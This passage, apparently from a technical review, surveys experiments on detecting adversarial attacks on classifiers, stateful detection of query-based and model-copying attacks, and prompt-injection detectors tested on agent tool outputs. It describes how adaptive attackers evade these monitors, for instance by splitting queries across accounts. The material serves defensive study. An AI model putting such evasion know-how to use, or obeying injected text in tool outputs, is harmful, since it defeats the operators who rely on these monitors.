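$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

In the traffic-sign example at the start, the clear frame had logits of 6, 1.5 and 1, so its margin was 4.5, and the logits would have to move by at least 3.2 to change the answer. The odd frame had a margin of 0.5, and a movement of 0.35 could change its answer. A single pass through the network already provides the margin, so consistency can add information only if the logits move by different amounts for correct and incorrect answers with the same margin.

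On clean pictures, measuring how much a classifier's output changes when the picture is slightly blurred or compressed adds little to what the margin already shows. Among pictures with similar margins, the size of the change separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance. The check is more useful under attack, because an attack can create a large margin that collapses when the picture is slightly altered. Checking consistency is therefore worth the extra computation where there is reason to distrust the confidence itself, but for ordinary mistakes an operator would do better to use confidence.

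### Very small attacks

Low confidence may still reveal an attack if the attacker can change the picture only very slightly. Suppose the margin changes by at most s per unit of distance between two pictures. An attack of length ε that changes the label has to cross the boundary, where the margin is zero, so the wrong answer has a margin of at most sε. A monitor that rejects every picture with a margin of sε or less will therefore catch every successful attack of length ε or less.

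Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, built detectors on this principle. For an ordinary network nobody knows a useful value of s, so their detectors estimate it separately for each input:

1. Classify the picture and compute its margin.
2. Push the picture towards another class with a short attack of the defender's own.
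3. Measure how fast the margin changed along the way.
4. Reject the picture if its margin is no larger than an attack within the chosen distance could have produced.

They tested two versions against four standard attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These results are for the version that also compares the picture with a nearby point of high margin. On ImageNet, with a transformer classifier and a Euclidean distance of 0.1, it caught all the attacks with a false-positive rate of 3.6%. A²D, an earlier detector that measures how hard it is to change a picture's label by altering the picture, caught 89.5% with a false-positive rate of 11.2%. At a distance of 1.0, the new detector caught 99.3% of attacks but flagged 26.6% of clean pictures, while A²D caught 93.1% and still flagged 11.2%.

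The distances in this test are tiny. In a colour image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 0.1 spread evenly over all the values changes each one by about 0.07 of a brightness step, and even a distance of 1.0 changes each by less than one step.

On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every attack at all four reported distances, but its false-positive rate rose from 15.6% at a distance of 0.05 to 29.9% at 0.1, 75.8% at 0.3 and 93.6% at 0.5. These false positives help reconcile the result with Kalita and Singh's. A change of 2/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has a Euclidean length of 0.43, so their smallest attack falls in the range where the margin test rejects most clean pictures. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different networks.

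A more robust classifier makes the margin test more useful. When Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on attacked pictures, the false-positive rate at a distance of 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. They also used a network whose sensitivity has a known limit, which allows a guarantee for every picture. Guaranteed detection had a false-positive rate of 10.5% at 0.1 and 95% at 1.0. These false-positive rates are consistent with Tramèr's theorem that guaranteed detection is about as hard as robust classification.

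Speed may also be an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues say a self-driving car's perception system has tens of milliseconds available, but their faster version took 190 milliseconds per ImageNet picture on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip.

### Simplifying the input

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2018, checks whether removing fine detail from a picture changes the classifier's answer. The monitor classifies the original and a copy with fewer brightness levels or with neighbouring pixels smoothed, and raises an alarm if the two answers differ.

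For example, a picture might store brightness in 256 levels, and the monitor might reduce them to 16 bands. Levels 128 to 143 then become one band. An attacker's change to a pixel from 130 to 134 disappears, but a change from 142 to 146 survives because it crosses into the next band. The method works when enough of the attack disappears while the features that identify the object remain.

Blurring and JPEG compression in the consistency score work in much the same way. Kalita and Singh's results suggest that removing detail matters more than disturbing the picture at random. A version of their score that only added noise had an AUROC of 0.583 against the smallest attack and 0.061 against the largest, far worse than the version with all six changes. Stronger simplification may remove more of the attack, but it also changes more answers for clean pictures. As they made all six changes stronger,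 the score's AUROC for finding ordinary mistakes fell steadily from 0.903 to 0.755.

### Internal features

Detectors that read a network's internal activity need a measure of how unusual it is. The operator first runs clean pictures through the network and records the activity in a layer near the end, which is a long list of numbers called features. For each class, the operator computes the average list, μ, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. A new picture with features h has the Mahalanobis distance

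$$d = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

from the class. This is ordinary distance, adjusted so that a deviation counts for more in a direction where clean pictures rarely vary. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance is too large.

In Kalita and Singh's attack test, the AUROC of this distance rose from 0.723 to 0.875 as the attack grew, while consistency became less useful. The best score, with an AUROC between 0.888 and 0.936, combined the two ideas by measuring how far the internal features moved when the monitor made the six small changes. It needs the same seven passes as consistency, so an operator with access to the model's internals would have little reason to use the labels alone.

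Boughdiri and colleagues also combined instability with internal features. Their system, AEGIS, first runs an attack-recognition network, then classifies several randomly changed copies of the input and computes five numbers. These measure how often the answer changes, how much the results for the copies differ, how spread out the class probabilities are, and how similar the features remain in early layers and in middle layers. A further classifier uses these numbers to make a decision. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, AEGIS had an AUROC of 0.921. The test covered two attacks that alter pixels throughout the picture, plus patches, geometric distortions and changes to properties such as texture. AEGIS had learned to recognise these same five kinds of attack, so the result is weak evidence that it can detect other kinds.

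### Sparse-autoencoder features

Individual features in a network are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that converts the features into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original features from that list. Some entries in the list may respond mainly to attacked pictures.

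SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, protects a vision-language model with three billion parameters. Its developers trained the autoencoders on 500,000 ordinary samples. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time. The developers then ran 800 clean and 100 attacked pictures through the model and kept the 256 features that responded much more strongly to the attacked ones. SAEgis counts these features in a new picture, averaging over its parts.

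The experiments used two collections of everyday pictures and one of medical images, with three attacks designed to make a model misdescribe a picture. The version of the detector that averages three layers caught 97% of attacks when the test pictures came from the same collection as those used to set it up. The reported precision implies a false-positive rate of about 2%, which was the target. On a different collection, it caught 96% of attacks, but the false-positive rate averaged about 8% and ranged from 1% to 22%.

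The simpler detector based on average patterns of activity caught almost every attack on a new collection, but its average precision fell to 71%. SAEgis averaged 93% there, so its longer list seems to work better on new kinds of picture. The advantage was much less clear for new attacks. With a single layer near the language model, SAEgis caught only 35 of 100 attacks of a new type on one collection, and averaging three layers raised this to 99. Its developers did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

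Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that detectors that read internal features share a weakness, citing evidence that attackers can produce inputs whose internal activity looks normal. Their own detector repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters and records how the model's error varies on the new input and on a small set of trusted inputs. If the model handles the new input in the usual way, its error on that input should rise and fall with its error on some of the trusted inputs, so the detector treats a weak correlation as suspicious.

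Keenan and colleagues mainly tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants during training and later activates with a trigger. They describe their evidence on adversarial examples as preliminary. The method is promising mostly as a second check, since it may make different mistakes from detectors that read the features directly.

### Disagreement with a second model

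An operator without access to a model's internals can run a second classifier on the same input and raise an alarm when the two outputs differ. This can detect attacks that affect the two models differently, but an attack made for one model often causes the same error in the other, because separately trained models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that an image is safe.

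Using disagreement to detect attacks also causes many false alarms. If two classifiers are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, exactly one of them is wrong on 9.5% of clean images, so the false-positive rate would be at least that high. Models whose mistakes overlap would raise fewer false alarms but would also be more likely to fail together under attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related method that compares a classifier with a smoothed version of itself, which classifies hundreds of noisy copies of the picture and takes a majority vote. Their strictest detector combined this comparison with a check on how much change the majority answer could withstand. It caught between 93.5% and 100% of attacks on CIFAR-10 but flagged at least 93% of clean pictures, so it was nearly useless. This result is weak evidence about comparing two independently trained models,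 because the detector included the additional check and both versions share one underlying network.

Kalita and Singh's ensembles are also only a partial test. Each had five final layers on one shared network. Using the layers' combined confidence to detect ordinary mistakes gave an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single final layer. Adding a second model that shares most of its computation with the first takes little extra computation, but it seems to help very little.

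### The chip's power use

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects attacks on very small models by measuring the chip's power use. It is intended for devices whose owner has bought a model but can't inspect it. A chip's power use depends on the data it processes, so an adversarial input that produces unusual activity in the model may also make the power use slightly unusual.

Before deployment, the operator records the chip's power use for about 100 harmless inputs of each class. One recording becomes the template for its class, and its correlations with the others give a normal range. When a new input arrives, the monitor records power use during the model's final layer, filters out noise and compares the recording with the template for the predicted class. To avoid detection, an attacker who makes the classifier mistake a stop sign for a yield sign must therefore also make the chip's power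 use resemble that of a genuine yield sign.

Paul and Zuzak tested three models on two microcontrollers. The models recognised handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and spoken keywords. They used three standard attacks, including PGD. Across 318,400 inputs, the monitor missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. Detection on the chip added about 1.6 milliseconds to a classification that took about 1 millisecond.

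The 40 misses were 0.016% of the attacks, which implies about 250,000 attacks and 68,000 harmless inputs. If the harmless inputs were independent, having no false alarms among them would put the false-positive rate below about 0.005%. At that rate, most alarms would be real even if only 100 in a million inputs were attacks. However, the data sets contain far fewer distinct pictures than an operating device would process.

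The published formula is also hard to reconcile with this result. It divides the difference between the new value and the average for harmless recordings by the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that average. With 100 harmless recordings, the standard error is only a tenth of the standard deviation of individual recordings. At Paul and Zuzak's threshold, the formula would flag any input more than about half a standard deviation from the average, which is over 60% of harmless inputs if the values follow a normal distribution. The software presumably uses a different calculation, which another laboratory would need to identify before relying on the figures.

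Power use also doesn't show why an input looks unusual. Paul and Zuzak note that a hardware fault, an ageing chip or an updated model could trigger the same alarm. The operator has to repeat the setup for each combination of chip and model, and update it as the device ages.

### Tree ensembles

Many deployed classifiers for tabular data, such as bank records with one row per customer, are tree ensembles rather than neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record, such as whether income is below a certain amount, until the record reaches an endpoint called a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. An attacker changes a few values so that the record reaches different leaves in enough trees to alter the total.

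In *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Perini and colleagues look for records that reach unusual combinations of leaves. A model with eight small trees had 385,214 possible combinations, so its 20,600 training records of Californian housing could cover only a small part of them. An attack may produce a record that looks ordinary but reaches a combination far from any in the training data.

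The detector stores the combination of leaves that each correctly classified training record reaches across the model's trees. When a new record arrives, the detector finds the stored combination with the same predicted class that differs in the fewest trees. The number of differing trees is the suspicion score. For example, if a model has 100 trees and a new loan application reaches the same leaves as the closest approved training application in 92 of them, its score is 8. If a slightly altered application matches its closest approved application in only 60 trees, its score is 40.

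The tests covered eight data sets, six tabular and two of images, and three kinds of tree ensemble. Each test set had 2,000 ordinary records and 2,000 adversarial ones made with four attack methods. The detector outperformed all four alternatives, which were flagging low-confidence predictions, two general outlier detectors and a method from work on neural networks. The comparison with confidence matters because some attacks on trees also produce confident wrong answers.

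A legitimate customer with an unusual financial history might also reach a rare combination of leaves and cause a false alarm. However, the detector needs no second model, and comparing lists of small whole numbers is fast. Devos and colleagues point out that many detectors for neural networks transfer poorly to trees. A tree's output stays constant over a range of values and then jumps, so testing small changes to a record often gives a detector no information.

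### When the attacker knows the detector

Earlier detectors that seemed to work against fixed attacks often failed once the attacker knew how they worked. Kalita and Singh therefore separately tested four of their CIFAR-10 classifiers against an attacker who knew about the consistency score. They varied how much the attacker prioritized evading detection.

| Priority on evasion | Attack success at 4/255 | Detection AUROC at 4/255 | Attack success at 8/255 | Detection AUROC at 8/255 |
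|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Moderate | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| High | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

When the attack gave high priority to evading the detector, the attacked pictures looked more consistent than clean ones, and the detector failed completely to spot them. But with perturbations of up to 4/255, this attack changed the classifier's answer only 6% of the time, so most of the attacks that the detector missed were harmless. Among the attacked pictures, the detector's score still separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

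The share of attempts that both fool the classifier and avoid an alarm matters most to a defender. When the attack gives high priority to evading the detector, that share can't exceed 6% at this budget. Moderate priority, the middle row, is probably more worrying. The share could be far higher there, since 70% of attacks succeeded and an AUROC of 0.67 means the detector separated them poorly from clean pictures. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of adaptive attack, and a better one might succeed often while rarely being detected.

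Zhang and colleagues measured the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. When the attacker knew their detectors, no attack on CIFAR-10 did both, and on ImageNet at most 2.8% did for one version and 0.9% for the other. This is stronger evidence than an AUROC, but on CIFAR-10 the detectors also reject many clean pictures, which makes them hard to evade. Paul and Zuzak found no successful evasion of their power monitor in 500 runs for each attack. Their attacker only adjusted the strength of standard attacks on one representative picture from each of two collections, so this was a fairly easy test.

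Whether a success rate of 6% is low enough depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker who can present only one altered picture at a staffed checkpoint has a 6% chance of success, compared with 98% without evasion. One who can upload 40 different pictures to an online service, each with an independent 6% chance, has a 92% chance that at least one will succeed. The failed attempts would also raise few alarms, so the operator might notice the attack only by looking at the uploads together.

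## Experiments on detecting attacks from sequences of queries

The 40 uploads in the last example would be hard to link, because the pictures need not have anything in common. Uploads are much easier to link when an attacker builds an adversarial example by trial and error on the live service. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker who sees only the model's answers has to submit many copies of the picture with small random differences, take a small step in the most promising direction, and repeat. The search also ends close to the original, because the finished picture must still look like it.

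In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive queries in an attack on ImageNet images were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs. This similarity can help reveal an attack, because few honest customers send hundreds of nearly identical pictures.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

To use this clue, a monitor stores a compact fingerprint of each query and compares every new query with the stored ones. Blacklight, the detector that Li, Shan and colleagues built, makes a fingerprint in four steps:

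1. Round the pixel values into coarse bands, as in feature squeezing.
2. Lay the values out in a row and slide a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. Apply a hash function to each window, together with a secret random value. A hash function turns data into a number that changes completely if any of the data changes, and recovering the data from the number is impractical.
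4. Sort the hashes and keep the top 50.

Nearly identical pictures share most of their windows, so their fingerprints share most of their hashes. Blacklight flags a query that shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any single stored query.

A monitor can also wait for several close matches. Suppose two pictures count as close if they share more than 25 hashes, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new picture is close to three stored ones. In this made-up example, a customer sends six pictures:

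| Query | Picture | Hashes shared with earlier queries | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop sign | None stored yet | 0 |
| 2 | Dog | 0 with query 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Stop sign, altered | 41 with 1, 0 with 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Stop sign, altered | 36 with 1, 0 with 2, 43 with 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Stop sign, altered | 24 with 1, 0 with 2, 37 with 3, 44 with 4 | 2 |
| 6 | Stop sign, altered | 21 with 1, 0 with 2, 29 with 3, 38 with 4, 45 with 5 | 3 (alarm) |

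By query 5 the picture differs too much from the first one to match it, so the alarm comes only at query 6. If one match were enough, the alarm would come at query 3, but a customer who photographed the same sign twice might also trigger it.

### The first detectors

Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to convert each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar numbers. Their monitor keeps a separate history for each account. It averages the distance from a new query to the 50 closest queries in the history and raises an alarm if the average is too small. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would raise an alarm if someone sent them in random order.

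In their design, the operator cancels an account after an alarm, so the number of alarms is roughly the number of accounts an attacker needs. They tested two standard attacks, and both always succeeded eventually. One took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 alarms, and the other took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both triggered about one alarm every 51 queries, which is the maximum rate for a rule that needs 50 neighbours. Attackers who knew about the detector triggered fewer alarms, but still at least 82 on average for each adversarial example.

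Blacklight responds much sooner. Li, Shan and colleagues tested it with five attacks on handwritten digits, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded. For four of the attacks, the first alarm came after an average of two to seven queries. For the fifth, which starts from a picture of another class and slowly changes it toward the original, the first alarm came after 19 to 48. On ordinary test pictures, the false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

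Blacklight also rejects the queries it flags instead of closing the account, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries under this policy. Chen and colleagues' detector clears its history after each alarm, so it flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries in a comparison on CIFAR-10. Attackers who continued after an alarm succeeded against this detector in 78% to 100% of cases.

### Harmless look-alikes

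These low false-positive rates were measured on collections of unrelated photographs. A fixed security camera may send almost the same picture every second, and a detector that checks only for similarity has little basis for distinguishing those pictures from an attacker's queries. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) submitted each frame of face videos as a query, and Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames.

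Their own method flagged 0.23%. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, so related queries form a connected group, and adds up the similarities within each group. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals. A small neural network then examines how the links are arranged, because an attack tends to produce clusters of copies joined by steps, while harmless look-alikes form looser, scattered groups.

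The method needs a group of more than 15 queries before it can analyze their arrangement, so it is slower than Blacklight. Across six attacks on four image datasets, with attacks making up 1% of the queries, it took an average of 20.2 queries to detect an attack, compared with 5.14 for Blacklight. It flagged 96% of attack queries, compared with Blacklight's 71%, and its average false-positive rate was 0.04%, compared with Blacklight's 0.77%. Blacklight's average false-positive rate depends heavily on a single test on handwritten digits, where the rate was 13%. In the other tests it was at most 0.14%, so the difference between the two methods is usually smaller than the difference between their averages. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their neural network on examples of the same six attacks, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

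Even with a false positive rate of 0.04%, only about one in five alarms would be real on the service in the earlier example, which receives 100 attacks among a million daily inputs.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a check on how the model's output probabilities change across similar queries. The monitor first collects groups of at least 15 similar queries. For each query in a group, it looks up the probability the model gave to the class it chose for the first query. During an attack, this probability tends to follow a trend, because the attacker uses each answer to choose later queries. Across harmless similar queries, such as stills from a fixed camera, it should go up and down at random. The monitor applies the Ljung-Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, and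 raises an alarm if the dependence is strong enough. The operator always has the probabilities, so it can run the test even if customers can't see them.

They tested the monitor on four kinds of query sequences, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet.

| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated photographs | One photograph with random noise | Camera stills |
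|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity and trend | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Blacklight with its usual settings flagged all 100 sequences of camera stills, and the new monitor again made no mistakes. Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but also about half of its detections, so the output probabilities seem to contain information beyond similarity.

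There were no false alarms among 300 harmless sequences, but the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. In a separate test on mixed streams of queries, the new monitor detected attacks within an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 6% for the ImageNet streams but define the term in two ways. The figure could mean that 6% of harmless queries raised an alarm, which would be far too many for a busy service, or that 6% of flagged queries were harmless.

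The harmless sequences were also fairly easy to tell from attacks, because the cameras didn't move. A car approaching a stop sign would send a series of similar pictures that the model would classify with steadily rising confidence, which might well trigger the test.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A looser similarity threshold catches attacks whose queries are further apart, but it also matches more harmless pictures. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived an upper limit on the true-positive rate for a given false-positive rate.

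The idea is easiest to see when each query is a single number. Harmless queries scatter around whole numbers, and the attacker adds a random change with standard deviation β to one of them. The monitor rounds every query to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if the result matches an earlier one. The limit is then

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - 2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)\right)(1-\text{FPR})$$

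where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If β is 0.5 and the false-positive rate is 1%, the monitor can catch at most 69% of the attacker's queries. Accepting a false-positive rate of 10% raises the limit only to 71%. If the attacker doubles β, the limit at 1% falls to 39%.

For pictures, suppose the distance between two fingerprints is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the pictures themselves. Let M be the average distance between two harmless pictures and ‖δ‖ the length of the attacker's random change. Hooda and colleagues write the general limit with gamma functions, but it is equivalent to

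$$\text{TPR} \le P\!\left(\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\text{FPR}}\right)$$

The proof first shows that a low false-positive rate means the threshold can't be much larger than the usual distance between harmless images. It then shows that a monitor with that threshold misses any large enough change.

This limit is very loose for real photographs. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a random change with β = 0.01 moves a CIFAR-10 photograph a distance of about 0.55. Unrelated photographs are typically many times further apart, so the formula allows almost perfect detection at any false-positive rate. It shows which quantities matter, but an operator couldn't use it to predict how well a detector will work.

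The false-positive rate in the general limit is also for a single pair of harmless pictures, whereas a monitor compares each query with every query it has stored. If one pair in a billion matched by chance, a monitor with a million stored queries would raise false alarms on about 0.1% of harmless queries.

Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a second detector on collections of up to a million pictures. Both detectors could catch more attack queries only by raising more false alarms, and both did worse when the queries were more widely spaced. But wider spacing gave the attacker poorer information about how to change the picture, so avoiding detection made the attack less effective.

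Tests against attackers who adapt to the detector's responses had mixed results. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that such attackers succeeded in 78% of attempts against Blacklight and 4% against their own method. Their method's highest failure rate was 20%, against an attack on CIFAR-10 that sometimes succeeds within ten queries, which is too few for the method to recognise a pattern. Lee and colleagues recorded no successes against the similarity stage of their monitor within 50,000 queries, but they tested only 20 images from each dataset.

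### Accounts, storage and privacy

An attacker can easily weaken a monitor that keeps a separate history for each account by dividing the queries among many accounts. This may be expensive, though, if each account requires a payment card or a phone number. Blacklight and the 2024 method avoid the problem by comparing queries across all accounts. When Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed the queries of four attacks into ordinary traffic, their method still caught 94% to 97% of the attack queries, with a false-positive rate of 0.06% to 0.07%.

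However, a query history shared across customers can also cause false alarms. If thousands of unrelated customers upload slightly different copies of a news photograph, their queries will look alike. Mistakenly rejecting one query harms a customer much less than closing their account.

Blacklight's storage needs seem modest. Li, Shan and colleagues estimate that it needs about 2 gigabytes for a million fingerprints. It compared a query with 100,000 stored ones in a few milliseconds. They suggest deleting the history every day or so. An attacker could in principle continue across many deletions, but they calculated that even the fastest of their five attacks would then take about three years.

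Storing fingerprints also reduces the privacy risk, since the operator doesn't have to keep customers' pictures. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason for storing encoded queries. But staff who have only hashes can't look at the pictures that raised an alarm, which makes it harder to tell an attacker from a security camera. An operator could keep the pictures for a few hours and then delete all but those that raised an alarm, although this would still expose some honest customers' pictures to staff.

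### Queries meant to copy a model

An attacker who wants to copy a model needs answers from across its whole range, so the queries may be much less alike than those used to alter one picture. PRADA, an early detector from 2019, therefore examines the overall pattern of distances between queries. According to Chen and colleagues, it raises an alarm when the distances don't follow a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve), but it is not robust to attackers who disguise their queries.

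SEAT, a 2021 detector, looks for the similar queries that some model-copying methods produce. Hooda and colleagues report that it can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that PRADA and SEAT work well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail when an attacker imitates ordinary use. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that some honest customers' queries look malicious.

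Attacks that copy a language model are harder to detect because the attackers can use ordinary text, such as encyclopedia passages and exam-style questions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as traffic monitoring, because the evidence in one query may be weak but can build up over many requests.

Averaging suspicion scores over many queries can make copying much easier to detect. Suppose a monitor gives each query a score with a standard deviation of 1, and the average score is 0 for ordinary queries and 0.2 for queries used to copy the model. The AUROC for a single query is 0.56, barely better than chance. If the scores are independent, averaging 400 queries from each customer raises it to 0.998. If the attacker splits the 400 queries evenly among 40 accounts, the AUROC for each account falls to 0.67. AI companies say some real copying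 campaigns have divided their queries among accounts on a much larger scale.

Averaging removes random variation but not lasting differences between customers. A teacher who sends thousands of exam questions to prepare a course might also have an average score of 0.2, and a longer history would only make the monitor more likely to classify the teacher as an attacker.

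## Experiments on detectors of prompt injection

A single email can carry a complete prompt injection, so a detector may have only one piece of text to examine rather than a series of queries. That text may be a user's message or a tool output, which is whatever an agent gets back when it opens an email, reads a web page or searches a database.

### How the detectors work

Most detectors on offer are trained text classifiers. Their developers collect texts with and without injections and train a model to give each text a score between 0 and 1, usually with an alarm above 0.5. The simplest version gives every word a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

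$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Here xᵢ measures how prominent word i is in the text, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier of this kind in *PIDS-Bench*. The words that raised its score included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". People trying to prevent an attack use much the same words as attackers, so the classifier gave a 0.85 probability of being an attack to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model) that would resist hijacking.

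Newer classifiers are mostly small language models that process each word in its context, so they could in principle distinguish an instruction from a discussion of one. Many accept only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the operator has to split a long document and score every part.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. The operator gives it the user's request and a tool output, and asks whether the output contains text meant to make the assistant go beyond that request. The score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

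$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, the score is 0.75. A judge can take into account that the user asked for a message to be forwarded, which an ordinary classifier cannot do because it never receives the request. But the result depends on the wording of the question, and every tool output must pass through a model with billions of parameters. The judge also processes the attacker's text, so it may be open to injection too.

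Another method measures how improbable the text is. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of N tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If every token of an email has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Some attackers use automated searches that produce jumbled strings of characters, which might have a perplexity of 5,000. A filter can catch such strings easily, but an injection in plain English is about as probable as any other sentence. Harmless part numbers and computer code may also look improbable. Shire and Kim cite tests by Jain and colleagues in which none of several input filters, including perplexity, gave robust protection against all types of attack on its own.

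An operator with access to the model's internals can look for signs that a request conflicts with the agent's instructions. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, did this for agents with a narrow purpose, such as a recipe assistant:

1. Write about 30 pairs of requests, each with one request outside the agent's purpose (why people should recycle) and one inside it (how to make a cake).
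2. Run the requests through the model and record each layer's activity, h, at the last token.
3. In each layer, average the differences between the paired requests. This gives a direction, v.
4. For a new input, compute h·v/‖v‖, which measures how far the activity points in that direction.
5. Combine the values from the most informative layers and raise an alarm if the result passes a threshold.

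When Wang and colleagues translated these directions back into words, the results included "sorry", "cannot", "outside" and "irrelevant". Injected requests scored lower than plain requests outside the agent's purpose, but in the later layers they still scored well above permitted requests. They report that the detector missed fewer than 1% of attacks, and they set it up without examples of attacks. But the approach suits a recipe assistant better than an email assistant. Forwarding messages is part of an email assistant's job, so an injected order to forward one might not look like a violation.

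No type of detector has performed best in every test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared small language models with classifiers based on words, meaning and structural signs, such as text that imitates a system prompt. The language models did best overall, but a simple word-based classifier was competitive on a test with harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Structural signs added small gains in some settings. Akinrele and Gowda also found that a detector could rank attacks above harmless prompts quite well and still make poor decisions when held to a low false-positive rate.

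### Testing detectors on tool outputs

Developers usually test detectors on collections of prompts, which look quite different from the records and lists that an agent's tools return. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) therefore tested fifteen detectors and two judges on tool outputs from two agent benchmarks.

One of these, AgentDojo, simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and lists the tool calls that solve each one. Liu ran these calls without a language model and with no attacks in the data, so the 339 outputs from the 97 tasks were certain to be harmless.

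Liu produced attacked outputs by placing known injections wherever AgentDojo lets an outsider write and repeating the same calls. Liu then compared the results with the clean versions and labelled an output as injected if it had changed and harmless otherwise. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo rearranges line breaks, so this method mislabelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. Detectors that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

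The other agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed its 675 tasks and got 1,533 harmless outputs. Liu then added injections to product names, which an outside seller might write, and got 584 attacked outputs. For comparison, Liu used BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts injections into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The table shows some of the results. The false-positive rates are at each detector's default threshold. The detection rates for each test are at the threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate on that test.

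| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
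| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen detectors on AgentDojo. Choosing it for its BIPIA score would have left an agent with almost no protection at that false-positive rate.

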